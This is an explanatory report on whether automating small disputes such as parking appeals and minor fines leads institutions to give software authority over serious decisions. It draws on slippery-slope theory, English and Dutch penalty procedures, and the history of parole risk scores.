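# Whether automating small disputes leads to machine authority over serious ones

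## The claim and how it can be tested

Automated adjudication is the use of software to decide a dispute, a penalty or an entitlement, or to draft the decision for a person to issue. Government agencies, courts, insurers and online marketplaces all use it. Supporters often name parking appeals, traffic fault, small money claims and routine insurance claims as the safe place to start, because a wrong answer there costs someone a modest sum and an appeal can correct it. Critics mostly worry that an institution that has grown comfortable with machine decisions on small matters will start using them in decisions about liberty, livelihood or health, without anyone asking whether that makes sense.

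Both sides are predicting how institutions behave, and there is now a fair amount of history to test their predictions against. Testing them takes some care, because when a system for small disputes is followed by one for serious disputes, the sequence looks much the same whether or not the first contributed to the second.

In this report, a "low-stakes" decision is one that people treat as minor because the sum or penalty in each case is small. People disagree about whether this is a sensible way to sort decisions and who should do it.

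### A parking appeal, step by step

Suppose a driver is charged for overstaying in a car park and appeals, saying the payment machine was not working. Unity5, a company that sells parking-enforcement software, has been building an AI assistant for such appeals. According to Unity5's *How AI for parking enforcement is making life easier for Parking Managers*, the assistant takes in the driver's evidence, the log of the driver's conversation with a support chatbot, and the details of the contravention from the operator's case system, then produces guidance on whether to accept or decline the appeal. A member of staff still makes the decision. In *From Friction to Flow*, Unity5 promises to relieve staff "without taking the decision out of human hands". If the appeal is declined and the charge arose on private land in Britain, the driver may be able to appeal to POPLA (Parking on Private Land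 Appeals), an independent review service.

That is a machine-assisted decision, meaning one that a person issues after a machine has summarised, scored or drafted it. A machine-made decision takes effect without a person deciding the case. Finland has an example of about the same size, in which people who owe a fine ask for more time to pay. The Legal Register Centre, the Finnish agency that enforces fines, lets software alone settle a request that meets the conditions in its *Decisions on the use of automation*. The applicant must be an individual with a delivery address in Finland who applies online, asks for no more than a year, and gives illness, unemployment or poor finances as the reason. The penalty must already be final or enforceable.

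The Finnish program applies a list of yes-or-no tests and doesn't have to consider anyone's guilt, while the parking assistant has to weigh a story about a faulty machine against the evidence. An institution that moved from the first kind of task to the second, with no person making the final decision, would be taking a larger step than one would expect from the sums of money involved.

### What the critics are claiming

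The worry is that a machine's authority will grow step by step without scrutiny. An institution delegates a small decision to a machine, and the results are good enough, with cases moving faster and few people complaining. Staff and the public get used to it. The institution later extends the system's role by giving it more serious matters, larger sums, more people or less human review. This extension takes effect without any prior open debate, evaluation or court test.

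Suppose the staff in the car-park office agree with nineteen out of twenty of the software's recommendations. The office then lets the software send rejections by itself. Later, the council that owns the car park buys the same product for housing-benefit appeals, as one line in a renewal contract that no councillor reads.

This story contains a causal claim, that the parking system made the benefits system more likely, and a procedural claim, that nobody examined the extension before it happened. Either can be true without the other. A parliament might debate for a year and then vote for an extension it would never have considered without the earlier, smaller system. An agency might gradually adopt automation without any debate, but its backlog would have made that necessary anyway. The critics are fully right only about cases where the first system made the second more likely and nobody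 examined the extension.

### How a small step can make a larger one likelier

The causal half has a well-developed theory, which the law professor Eugene Volokh set out in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He counts as a slippery slope any situation in which a decision A, which you might like, materially raises the probability that other people will bring about a decision B, which you oppose. The two decisions need not resemble each other, and there may be a good line between them. The risk depends on whether other voters, judges and legislators are likely to draw that line.

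That last point answers a common objection, which Volokh quotes from the philosopher Wibren van der Burg, that a society able to stop now will be able to stop later, so it need not stop yet. Volokh replies that the people making the decision change. Those who accept software for parking fines but would refuse it for prison sentences may not be the ones who decide about prison sentences.

He then separates several routes from A to B, which the metaphor of a slope tends to blur together.

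The simplest mechanism is lower cost. Volokh's example is cameras on street lamps. Proposal A would install cameras and reuse the tapes every day. Proposal B would add face recognition and a permanent archive. In his hypothetical electorate, 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want A but not B, and 60% want B but would accept A. However, 30% of the voters in the two pro-camera groups will vote no as long as the cameras still have to be bought.

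| Vote | Who votes yes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, before any cameras exist | 14% + 42% | 56%: passes |
| B, before any cameras exist | 42% | fails |
| B, after A has put the cameras up | 60% | passes |

No voter in this example changes their mind, yet B loses if it comes first and wins if it comes after A, because by then the cameras have been paid for. Voters who wanted A without B have therefore helped to bring about B. In adjudication, a council that has already paid to digitise its parking evidence and connect it to a model can add benefit appeals for little more than the price of a licence.

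Lack of experience is a similar obstacle. People who like an idea in principle may still oppose it because they expect officials to botch it. A modest trial that goes well removes that reason, but one that fails makes them warier than before.

Changed attitudes are a separate route. People tend to assume that if a rule exists, the reasons behind it are probably sound, as Volokh put it when he serialised the article on his blog, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*. A tribunal member who has watched software turn down parking appeals for five years may suppose that somebody, at some point, established that software is fit to turn down appeals. A related effect concerns what counts as moderate. Once A is in place, B is no longer the far end of the range, because some still bolder option C has taken that position, as Volokh explains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Attitude-Altering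 Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects, Plus …*

Busy people may tolerate a series of small changes without changing their views. Raising the ceiling for automatic decisions from £100 to £150 is not worth a campaign, and neither is the next rise. Anyone who does campaign risks looking petty or extreme, a deterrent that Volokh discusses in *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Desire to Avoid Seeming Extremist*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy.

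Political momentum depends on which side appears to be winning. A minister who has used software to clear a backlog of traffic cases can cite that success in the next round of reforms, when opponents will already have lost once.

Volokh also notes, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, that a middle position can collapse because it costs too much to run, especially when it requires people to make and review decisions case by case. Having a person check every machine draft is such a position, because it keeps much of the labour cost that the software was supposed to remove. Whoever controls the budget therefore has a standing reason to reduce the checking.

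Volokh describes mechanisms that could operate and illustrates them with hypotheticals. He says that he did not look closely at administrative decisions, which is where most automated adjudication happens. He also doesn't think that every mechanism applies everywhere. In his main example, whether gun registration leads to confiscation, he finds only the financial and legal savings fairly plausible. He notes that a first step can make the second less likely, by rousing opponents or by working badly. Silva (2026), in *LA couple fights $293 AI bus lane ticket*, reported on two Los Angeles residents who say their dashcam video shows them turning into a garage, not parking in a bus lane. A series of such stories could make it harder to win support for extending automation further. Route Fifty's *Human review, responsibility should be the ‘core feature’ of AI solutions* (2026) includes the argument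 that human review of automated parking tickets helps to prevent a community backlash.

Some of these routes leave evidence. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2003) argues that slippery slopes in law and public policy involve arguments as well as actions, because an action there usually needs a justification. If a parking system made it easier to introduce a benefits system, the business case for the benefits system might cite the parking system.

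### How a widening escapes notice

The voters in Volokh's camera example know exactly what they are voting for. The critics' full claim also needs an explanation of why nobody examines the extension from small disputes to serious ones. Three bodies of work help explain this, though each explains less than people sometimes assume.

Writers on surveillance and databases use "function creep" to mean, roughly, a system's gradual shift to uses beyond the purpose that people first accepted. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it more precisely as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...". "Transformative" means that the system's activity changes in kind, though each step looks like more of the same. Because the change is imperceptible, nobody debates it at the time, and "contestable" means that there was reason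 to. For Koops, then, anyone who calls an expansion function creep is asserting that it only seemed continuous and is calling for the debate that never took place.

Arif Kornweitz, in an essay for the AI Now Institute, gives the example of a system that controls workers' access to company grounds and that the company later uses to track attendance. Kornweitz thinks the word "creep" is misleading because it suggests an exception, and argues that algorithmic systems are built for many functions and normally change use. If Kornweitz is right, the first purchase deserves more scrutiny than its stated purpose would call for. Whether or not such changes are exceptions, the concept of creep applies to one system whose use changes. It does not cover a court that buys a new product because a neighboring parking office was happy with an old one, and it does not explain what caused the change.

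The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. She used the term "normalization of deviance" to describe how a practice that breaks an organisation's own safety norms comes to seem normal because nothing bad happens. Engineers had recorded erosion of the shuttle's O-ring seals on earlier flights. Each safe return made the next approval easier, until the people urging delay had to prove that a launch was unsafe. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) lists four mechanisms from this literature, none of which requires bad faith: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy (information that never reaches the people who could act on it), and the erosion of independent oversight.

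In an appeals office, for example, the rules might tell reviewers to open the evidence before they confirm a machine's draft. On a busy day, one reviewer might confirm a draft from the summary alone, without any bad consequences. A year later, everyone might work that way. (Psychologists use the term "automation complacency" for an individual's reduced checking of a machine that has usually been right.) The software would then have more authority, although no one had changed the code, the contract or the law. That counts as an extension, and official documents would not show it.

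The false assurance is a particular danger where the sums are small, because many people will pay a wrongful fine rather than contest it, and the lack of objections then looks like evidence of accuracy. In Amsterdam, cars photograph number plates and software checks the plates against a national register of parking rights. Inspectors review the images before a fine goes out, drivers have six weeks to object, and the City of Amsterdam rates the system as low risk. Yet the Dutch data protection authority estimates that camera enforcement of parking has produced some 500,000 wrongful fines nationwide (Borgesius, 2026).

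British figures support the same conclusion, though less firmly. POPLA received 107,202 appeals in the year to October 2025. Parking operators gave up on 39,522 of them and lost another 14,578, so just over half ended in cancellation, according to This is The Coast's *Key parking fine rules clarified by appeals body*. A low complaint rate is therefore poor evidence of a low error rate, though it doesn't follow that half of all parking charges are wrong, because drivers with a good case are presumably more likely to appeal.

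Automation is also hard to reverse. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) argued that translating rules and procedures into code makes them more permanent. Bureaucratic inertia and lobbying protect code from change, as they do written law, but code is also harder to see. Judges who work with a system every day may come to see its limits as natural.

The interpretation of a rule that gets locked in can be rather arbitrary. Crootof describes an experiment in which programmers automated the enforcement of speed limits. Programs that followed the letter of the law issued an average of 498.33 tickets for the test scenarios, while those that followed its intent issued an average of 1.50. The standard deviation within the first group was 453.42, so even programmers with the same instruction disagreed widely about what the rule required.

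Lock-in explains why a step is hard to undo but not why it should lead to another, and in principle it could freeze a small system at its original size. To explain why automation would expand, Crootof relies on an idea from Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman. On this view, machines are better suited to "codified" justice, which emphasises standard treatment and measurable criteria, and the more a legal system uses them, the more people will come to expect justice of that kind, at the expense of discretion and mercy. This would be an attitude-altering slope in Volokh's sense. Crootof predicted it from the nature of the technology and did not point to a court where it had happened.

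### Backlogs as a rival explanation

Suppose an agency automates its parking appeals in one year and its benefit decisions five years later. The obvious alternative to the critics' explanation is that a common cause, such as backlog or cost, led to both and would have produced the later automation even without the earlier one.

Such pressures are easy to find. Unity5 pitches its assistant to teams that have a backlog of appeals and must "do more with less". Route Fifty reports that many American cities have too few enforcement staff and turn to AI to issue tickets. POPLA's *Over 100,000 Motorists Appeal Private Parking Charges* (2026) reports that the British appeals service had a record caseload in 2025. Vendors have an interest in describing the need as urgent, but the backlogs are real, and benefit offices and criminal courts have them too.

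The common-cause account, like the critics' account, predicts that small cases will be automated first and grave ones later. Any sensible manager under pressure starts with cases that are simple and numerous and where mistakes do little harm, then moves on to harder ones as the software improves. Since both accounts predict this sequence about equally well, observing it should hardly change anyone's view of which is right.

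DoNotPay's expansion is weak evidence that automating small disputes leads to machine authority over serious ones. It began as a chatbot that helped people appeal parking tickets, and by 2019, as Crootof notes, it was also helping them report discrimination and request maternity leave. But DoNotPay helps people make claims and doesn't decide them, and a company with one working product will usually look for a second market whether or not the public has grown used to automation.

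Volokh had the same problem. Confiscation of some guns followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, but he says one cannot be sure that registration helped cause it. He explains in a footnote that he would have liked to base his article on real case studies, but that it is generally very hard to tell whether one legal change caused another or whether the second would have happened anyway.

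It is hard but possible to tell whether the small system led to the later one or both had a common cause. Evidence that the later system reuses the earlier one's code, contract, staff or legal powers favours the causal explanation, as does an official paper that cites the earlier success as a reason. If similar agencies with similar backlogs automated serious decisions at about the same time without starting small, that favours a common cause. The answer may well be mixed, with a backlog that would have led to automation eventually and a small system that brought it forward. Volokh's definition allows for this, because it only requires A to raise the probability of B.

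The documented cases are also a skewed sample, because scandals attract inquiries and a tool that only ever handled parking disputes does not. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own field. They chose three disasters because investigators had documented them so thoroughly, and they say that such cases show how the dynamics work but not how often they end in failure.

Suppose 100 agencies automate a small decision and ten of them later automate a serious one. A historian who studies only those ten will find that every one started small, and the progression will look inevitable, even though only one in ten of the agencies that started small went on to automate a serious decision. That rate also has to be compared with the rate among agencies that never started small. If ten in 100 of those also automated a serious decision, starting small made no difference. If only two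 did, it may have mattered a great deal. No register of agencies exists from which to calculate the real rates, and a handful of histories cannot supply them. Including systems that stayed small or were switched off at least guards against the mistake of studying only those that expanded.

### Five questions for every case

Histories as different as parole scores and eBay disputes are comparable only if each has to answer the same questions.

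1. What did the institution delegate first? The answer should give the task, the size of the stake, and whether the decision was machine-made or machine-assisted. Headlines about AI "deciding" appeals often blur that last distinction.

2. What did it extend? The system may have gained graver matters, larger sums, more people or less human review. Changes in everyday practice count, including a check that staff have stopped carrying out.

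3. Did the first step cause the extension? It is enough that the step made the extension materially likelier or brought it forward. A date that comes later is not evidence of this. Reused software or legal powers would be, and so would a comparison with similar institutions that skipped the small step.

4. Did anyone examine the extension before it took effect? An open debate, an evaluation or a court test would qualify. An inquiry five years afterwards would not, however thorough it was.

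5. What stopped or reversed it? Possible answers include a judgment, a statute, bad results, a hostile profession and a lack of money. A system that never grew needs an answer here too, because a legal ceiling will go on holding when the next backlog arrives, and a mere lack of interest may not.

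## Parking and traffic penalties, from court hearings to automatic convictions

England and Wales have been replacing court hearings for minor offences with cheaper procedures since 1960, starting with parking. The latest, which Parliament approved in 2022, would let software convict people who plead guilty online. Under the earlier procedures, wardens, police officers and magistrates decided cases. This history can therefore show whether a shortcut that lawmakers accept for trivial offences spreads to more serious ones, but not much about whether people come to trust software because it has usually been right.

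### From parking tickets to theft

Before 1960, a driver who parked illegally could expect a summons to a magistrates' court, where mostly unpaid lay judges try minor crimes. The Road Traffic and Roads Improvement Act 1960 created a cheaper alternative, the fixed penalty. A driver who found a notice on the car could pay a set sum, which ended the matter without a conviction, or refuse and let a court decide.

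Like this bargain, later procedures charged everyone the same amount, so nobody had to consider the circumstances, and gave a hearing only to people who insisted on one.

The Transport Act 1982 extended fixed penalties to moving offences such as speeding, including some that put penalty points on a driver's licence. The Criminal Justice and Police Act 2001 allowed police officers to give penalty notices for disorder, such as being drunk and disorderly. Ministers could add offences to the list by order, and in 2004, 44 years after the first fixed penalties for parking, they added theft and criminal damage. They intended the notices for minor cases, such as cheap goods taken from a shop, but theft carries a maximum of seven years in prison.

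This was an extension to more serious matters, but not automation, since an officer chose whether to issue each notice. The last part of the extension came through an order, which gets much less parliamentary time than a bill.

### One magistrate and a file

The next change kept convictions but removed the need for a courtroom hearing. Under the single justice procedure, which began in 2015, one magistrate decides minor cases from the case papers, with advice from a lawyer. The procedure covers offences that can't lead to prison. Defendants can ask for a hearing instead, but the magistrate can convict them if they don't reply to the notice. HMCTS, the courts service for England and Wales, runs a digital version, and the first police force to join it for traffic offences expected to use it for speeding and uninsured driving.

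At the end of September 2025, magistrates' courts had a record 373,084 open cases, half of them single justice cases, according to *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2025). The number of open single justice cases had grown by 17% in a year. These cases took considerably longer to finish in the following quarter, according to the next edition. The single justice procedure was meant to save court time but now has a backlog. That backlog would give ministers a reason to revive the idea of automatic convictions, though it can't explain why their predecessors first proposed them in 2016.

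Tristan Kirk, the courts correspondent of the London *Evening Standard*, ran a long campaign about prosecutions under this procedure, which he reported were often unlawful or not in the public interest. According to The Justice Gap, the government decided to consult on reform after that campaign. In August 2024 the Chief Magistrate declared a group of fare-evasion convictions void because the rail companies had no legal power to use the procedure for that offence. Tens of thousands of similar cases were open to the same objection.

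Magistrates handled the rail cases, yet the companies kept bringing them. Having a person in the process did not guarantee that anyone would check whether it was lawful.

Professional bodies differ in how harshly they judge the procedure. Barbara Mills, then chair of the Bar Council, which represents barristers, said in its *Private prosecution safeguards must be put in place* that the procedure and private prosecutions had both "led to miscarriages of justice". The Magistrates' Association, in *Magistrates back reforms to the regulation of private prosecutors*, defends the procedure as efficient and quick but asks for more scrutiny and better safeguards for vulnerable defendants.

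One proposal in the Ministry of Justice's *Oversight and regulation of private prosecutors in the criminal justice system consultation* (2025) would make private prosecutors engage with any written mitigation from the defendant before they go ahead with a case. The consultation closed in May 2025. More than a year later, the justice minister, Sarah Sackman (2026), told Parliament in *Private Prosecutions* that the government was still considering the responses.

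### How an automatic conviction would work

The *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* removes the magistrate as well. Its "automatic online conviction option" is open to adults and companies, but only for offences that the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, has named in regulations. These must be offences that only magistrates' courts try and that can't lead to prison. The prosecutor must first serve a written charge and a single justice procedure notice.

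Suppose a train company charges a passenger with travelling without a valid ticket. The passenger receives an electronic notice that explains the option. To accept it, the passenger sends back a notification pleading guilty and agreeing to the conviction and the penalty. The process does not allow the passenger to give an explanation. The Ministry of Justice's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Magistrates' Courts Act 1980*, which accompanied the first draft regulations, described it as a route for people who plead guilty and offer no mitigating circumstances.

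Under the Act, acceptance results in a conviction without a magistrate or anyone else looking at the evidence. In law, it still counts as a conviction by a magistrates' court. The passenger then owes a preset fine, a surcharge, prosecution costs and possibly compensation. An electronic notice lists the sums and gives the passenger 28 days to pay. Some driving offences could also carry penalty points, which can add up to a driving ban.

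As prosecutor, the train company would decide the compensation, up to a maximum set in the regulations, and the prosecution costs, for which the Act requires no maximum. The ministry had earlier planned a standardised amount for costs, according to Legal Futures' *Computer says 'guilty'*.

The ministry also said at that earlier stage that nobody would be "sentenced by a computer or algorithm", as Legal Futures reported. This is partly right, because ministers would fix the fine in advance and the software would have less to calculate than the Finnish program that gives people more time to pay. However, the ministry's memorandum describes "an entirely automated process which issues a predetermined standard penalty". That makes it a machine-made decision, though an unusual one, because the defendant's guilty plea settles the question of guilt.

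A lot then depends on whether defendants know that they are guilty. When a House of Commons committee debated the clause in November 2021, one critical MP argued that it treats a plea as pure administration and assumes that people need no help to decide whether they have committed an offence (Parallel Parliament, *Judicial Review and Courts Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate*, 2021). That assumption is risky for the passenger in the example. Railway byelaws excuse someone whose starting station had no working ticket machine or open ticket office. A passenger who doesn't know this might well plead guilty, pay, and be convicted of something that was not an offence. Kent Law Society also told the ministry's consultation that rail fare evasion could be the wrong sort of offence for automatic conviction.

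The Act also treats any notification that purports to come from the accused as having come from the accused. If someone else in the household clicked to accept, the conviction would presumably stand until a court set it aside.

On paper, setting aside a conviction is fairly easy. A magistrates' court can do it if the conviction appears unjust, even if no one has applied. A single magistrate can grant an application, but one who is inclined to refuse it must pass the case to a fuller court, where both sides can attend and argue. The court can also replace an unjust penalty with any sentence it could have given after an early guilty plea. The ministry also planned a short cooling-off period during which defendants could withdraw their agreement. These safeguards only help people who find out that something went wrong, and the passenger who had never heard of the byelaw would have no reason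 to apply.

### A power with no offences

To add an offence, the Lord Chancellor lays draft regulations, and both Houses of Parliament must approve them. Members can accept or reject the draft but can't normally amend it. Regulations of the same kind set the fines. Adding an offence that carries a prison sentence would require another Act of Parliament.

Before the system had handled any cases, ministers were planning to extend it. After the 2016 consultation, the ministry proposed to try automatic convictions on three offences and, if that worked, extend them to certain road offences, according to Local Government Lawyer's *MoJ to press ahead with online conviction plans*. The first bill to allow this ran out of time before the 2017 election, according to The Register's *Ministry of Justice scraps 'conviction by computer' law* (2017). When ministers returned to the idea, they chose the same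 three offences: having no valid train ticket, having no valid tram ticket, and fishing without a rod licence. In its memorandum, the ministry promised a review within two years "with a view to expanding the number of offences".

The finances also favoured expansion. The ministry expected to lose £168,000 in income at first and to make savings later "as more offences get added to the system". In Volokh's camera example, paying for the first step similarly makes the second look cheap, but here officials included the second step in their case for the first. Reviewers would have had to judge a trial whose expected savings depended on adding more offences.

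The ministry planned to count the eligible cases, the cases where prosecutors offered the option, the people who took it up and those who changed their minds while they still could. These figures would not show how many of the people who pleaded guilty had a defence, and high uptake would probably have looked like success even if many did.

There was also little earlier evidence. According to Parallel Parliament, the critical MP told the committee that an online system for motoring convictions had been running since 2015 with no public data on how many people used it, how they pleaded or what penalties they received. The single justice procedure had been running for only a year when the government consulted on going further. Most respondents agreed with the proposal, but a fifth disagreed, and some objected that no judge would be involved.

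*The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 (Commencement No. 4) Regulations 2023* brought the power of automatic conviction into force in November 2023. Ministers laid the regulations naming the three offences on 4 December and withdrew them on 23 January 2024, according to the timeline in UK Parliament's *Magistrates' Courts Act 1980 (Automatic Online Conviction and Standard Statutory Penalty)* (2023). As of late 2026, they don't appear to have explained why or laid a replacement, so the power is in force but there seems to be no offence for which a prosecutor can offer automatic conviction.

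The same Act extended written procedures to more serious crimes, with people still making the decisions. It provides for adults accused of offences that either a magistrates' court or the Crown Court can try, such as theft, to indicate in writing how they would plead. This indication isn't a plea, and they can withdraw it before trial. People worried about a slippery slope would watch for this written procedure being combined with the automatic one for minor offences. For now, the automatic procedure can't be used for offences that carry a prison sentence.

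### How the Netherlands bypassed the judge

The Netherlands began in a similar way and then gave its prosecutors much more power. A 1989 law, which Dutch lawyers call the Mulder Act, moved minor traffic offences from criminal to administrative law. A central agency sends the penalty to the vehicle's registered owner, who can appeal to a public prosecutor and then to a judge. Much of the work on camera-detected speeding is automatic, but the law's main effect was that a judge hears a case only if the owner appeals that far.

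A second law, passed in 2006 and in force from 2008, let prosecutors punish crimes that carry up to six years in prison without going to a judge. They can impose a fine, community service or a temporary driving ban, but not imprisonment. If the suspect objects in time, the case goes to court. Otherwise the penalty becomes final.

The Procurator General at the Dutch Supreme Court, whose job includes monitoring whether prosecutors obey the law, reported in 2014 on a sample of these penalties. In some files, the prosecution service had punished the suspect on evidence too weak to establish guilt. A judge would presumably have caught some of these errors, but judges see only the cases in which somebody objects.

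The dates don't really support reading the two laws as a progression from speeding tickets to serious crime. In 1983, six years before the Mulder Act, a reform had already allowed prosecutors to settle crimes in the same range by offering to drop the case in return for a payment. The 2006 law changed the effect of silence. Ignoring the old offer did not count as accepting it, so the prosecutor had to take the case to court or drop it. Under the new law, the punishment becomes final if the suspect does not respond.

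Prosecution staff made the mistakes that the Procurator General found, so the findings don't show how well software would judge evidence. The analogy is still useful because an institution that decides guilt in bulk and relies on the accused to complain will leave some of its errors uncorrected, and this should be equally true if software makes the decisions.

### A tribunal that stayed human

Meanwhile, most parking cases in England and Wales left the criminal courts. London got an independent parking appeals service in 1992, and a national body for areas outside London followed in 1999. That body, now called the Traffic Penalty Tribunal, handles appeals against penalties from more than 300 authorities for parking, bus lane and clean air zone violations, and littering from vehicles.

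According to the Traffic Penalty Tribunal's *Annual Report 2025–26*, nearly 95% of appellants conduct the whole appeal online, through a system called Fast Online Appeals Management. The driver and the authority use it to exchange evidence and messages. An independent lawyer, sitting as an adjudicator, then decides the case and gives full written reasons. In April 2026 the tribunal had 21 part-time adjudicators and a chief adjudicator. The report describes no use of AI in adjudicators' decisions and no plans for it.

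| Traffic Penalty Tribunal, 2025–26 | Number |
|---|---|
| Appeals registered | 24,357 |
| Statutory declarations and witness statements | 3,468 |
| Appeals allowed | 7,152 |
| of which the authority did not contest | 4,831 |
| Appeals refused | 10,029 |
| of which the driver withdrew | 337 |
| Decisions on the documents alone | 13,232 |
| Hearings by telephone or video | 3,297 |

Two-thirds of the successful drivers won because the authority dropped the case. Excluding those cases and the withdrawn appeals leaves about 12,000, of which drivers won roughly one in five. So adjudicators overrule the authorities in a fair number of contested cases, and the prospect of an independent decision probably leads authorities to drop some of the others.

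Adjudicators have no discretion and can't take mitigating circumstances into account. They find the facts and apply the regulations, which might look like ideal work for a machine, but finding the facts can mean deciding whether to believe someone. One driver's father said that a warning light had made her pull into a restricted bay, and that he arrived a few minutes later with a new battery for her key fob. The adjudicator would have expected her to stay with the car if her father was so close, and dismissed the appeal. A current AI model could probably reason this way, so technical difficulty is probably not why people still decide these appeals.

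One likely reason is that the regulations give the decision to an adjudicator, whose appointment needs the Lord Chancellor's consent. Letting a machine decide would therefore seem to require a change in the law. The tribunal also has little pressure to change because it has no backlog. It began recruiting after three adjudicators retired, and expected 11 new ones to start training in July 2026.

Automation has grown in enforcement instead. During the year, thirty more authorities took up powers to enforce moving-traffic offences, which they do with cameras, and appeals against those penalties rose from 852 to 1,963. Commercial tools such as Unity5's assistant are also used before a case reaches an independent reviewer. If cameras keep adding to the caseload, hiring more lawyers may no longer seem the obvious response.

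Joanna Smith, a High Court judge, told a London conference in June 2026 that there was "definitely scope" for using AI in decision-making, and that it could decide straightforward cases such as traffic or parking disputes, according to *Judge Says AI Could Be Used To Decide Simple Cases* (Janes, 2026). Traffic disputes vary in difficulty. A bus-lane penalty usually depends on a few recorded facts, while fault for a collision, the usual issue in a motor insurance claim, can be much harder to establish. Smith's remark changes no law, but the tribunal might not need a new law to have a machine draft its decisions, because an adjudicator who signs the draft is still formally the person who decides.

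### The five questions for both countries

| Question | England and Wales | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| What did the institution delegate first? | Parking offences, to wardens and police officers with a fixed sum | Minor traffic offences, to officials and partly automatic processing |
| What did it extend? | Fixed penalties to speeding, disorder and theft; trial on the papers; automatic conviction, so far unused | Penalties without a judge, to crimes carrying up to six years |
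| Did the first step cause the extension? | Probably, from the single justice procedure to automatic conviction; unclear before that | Doubtful |
| Did anyone examine it first? | Parliament did, with little data; orders and regulations get less scrutiny | Parliament did; the check on quality came later |
| What stopped or reversed it? | The bar on offences that carry prison; withdrawn regulations | The six-year ceiling, the ban on imposing prison, and a judge for anyone who objects |

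The best evidence that one step led to the next is in the 2022 Act, which requires a prosecutor to serve a single justice procedure notice before offering an automatic conviction. The newer procedure therefore depends legally on the older one. The evidence for the earlier links is weaker. Fixed penalties, trials on the papers and automatic convictions all save court time, so a parliament with crowded courts might have adopted the later ones even if it had never introduced fines for parking.

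Automatic conviction went through a consultation, a failed bill and a committee debate before it became law, which counts against the claim that nobody examined these steps. But MPs voted on it without figures from the online motoring system that most resembled it, and they left later additions to be made by regulations. The addition of theft to the penalty notices in 2004 shows how far such a power can reach.

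The immediate obstacle to automatic convictions is that ministers withdrew one set of regulations, and a new Lord Chancellor could lay another at any time. The bar on automatic convictions for offences that carry prison is much harder to remove, because that would take an Act of Parliament.

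## Risk scores, from parole and treatment to sentencing

Automatic conviction requires very little judgment from software. American parole boards and criminal courts have used statistics for a much harder task, estimating how likely a person is to commit another crime. The risk score usually comes from adding up facts about the person's record and circumstances. A board or judge still decides the case, so these decisions are at most machine-assisted. For the first few decades, clerks worked out the scores by hand from a table.

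Judges began receiving risk scores at sentencing after parole and probation offices had used them for years, which looks like the kind of spread critics fear. The scores are unusually well documented, and economists' measurements of what judges did with them don't fit that fear very well.

### How Burgess turned points into a failure rate

In 1926, prisoners escaping from an Illinois prison killed a deputy warden. Police then found letters in the office showing that the deputy warden and other officials had been selling parole for cash and political favours. According to Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, the governor tried to limit the damage by appointing a commission of outside experts. They included Ernest Burgess, a University of Chicago sociologist, who sat in on a colleague's statistics class to refresh his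 knowledge.

At that time, Illinois judges mostly set a wide range for a prison term, and parole officials chose the release date. Until 1927, a supervisor and three assistants made those decisions for a prison population of more than seven thousand, often spending two or three minutes with a prisoner, according to Harcourt's *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* (2003).

Burgess took the records of 3,000 men on parole, 1,000 from each of three prisons, and compared 22 facts about each man with whether he had violated his parole. The facts included the offence, the man's work record, his neighbourhood and his "social type", such as hobo, gangster or farm boy. A man earned one point for each of his categories with a violation rate below the average. The average at Joliet prison was 28.4%. Farm boys there had a rate of 16.7%, so they got a point, while hobos, at 70.5%, got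 none. The final score used 21 factors, all counted equally.

Burgess then grouped men by their points and counted how many in each group had violated parole. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) reprints the result.

| Points | Men | Violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
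| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

To use the table, a clerk would count a new candidate's points and read across. A man with 12 points belonged with a group in which 15.1% had failed.

The table was a weak guide to individual outcomes, despite its impressive-looking progression. It covers 1,000 men, of whom 285 violated parole. Someone who predicted that all of them would succeed would have been wrong 285 times. Someone using the table would predict failure only for the two lowest groups, where most men did fail, and would still have been wrong 243 times, or about 15% less often. Schuessler reports that two sociologists, Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan, did this kind of calculation for 22 published tables and found an average improvement of 16%.

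Even that overstates the table's accuracy, because Burgess tested his points on the same men whose records he had used to assign them. But the table was quite good at identifying men who could be released safely. Only four of the 208 men with 14 or more points violated parole.

The rates also went out of date. Ohlin compared the outcomes of 8,013 men paroled between 1936 and 1944 with predictions from an Illinois table based on releases from 1925 to 1935. The men did significantly better than predicted, so a board that trusted the old table would have overestimated how dangerous prisoners were.

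### From parole boards to judges

Illinois began using Burgess's method in 1932 and 1933, and its legislature paid for sociologists and actuaries to run it. By 1961, according to Harcourt, only one other state used statistical prediction in parole. If a working score in one state made wider use more likely, the effect took decades to appear.

The use of risk scores grew quickly from the 1970s. The federal parole authorities adopted a seven-item "Salient Factor Score", based mostly on a prisoner's criminal history, and its designers chose Burgess's method of adding points because it was simple. According to *Against Prevention*, Sapir's review of Harcourt's later book on the subject, two states had used prediction tools for parole by the mid-1970s, and at least twenty did by 2004.

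Bail scores seem to have started separately. In 1961 the Manhattan Bail Project in New York began giving arrested people points for ties to the community, such as a job or family nearby, and recommending release without bail for those who had enough.

Risk scores reached sentencing less directly. In the 1970s many states lost faith in parole, and Illinois, which had pioneered the tables, abolished parole release. Sentencing guidelines replaced it in much of the country, and Harcourt traces them partly to the guidelines that parole boards had developed in states such as Minnesota and Oregon. The federal sentencing commission tried several elaborate schemes before settling on a grid of 43 levels of offense seriousness by criminal history. The top of each sentencing range could exceed the bottom by no more than 25% or six months, whichever was greater.

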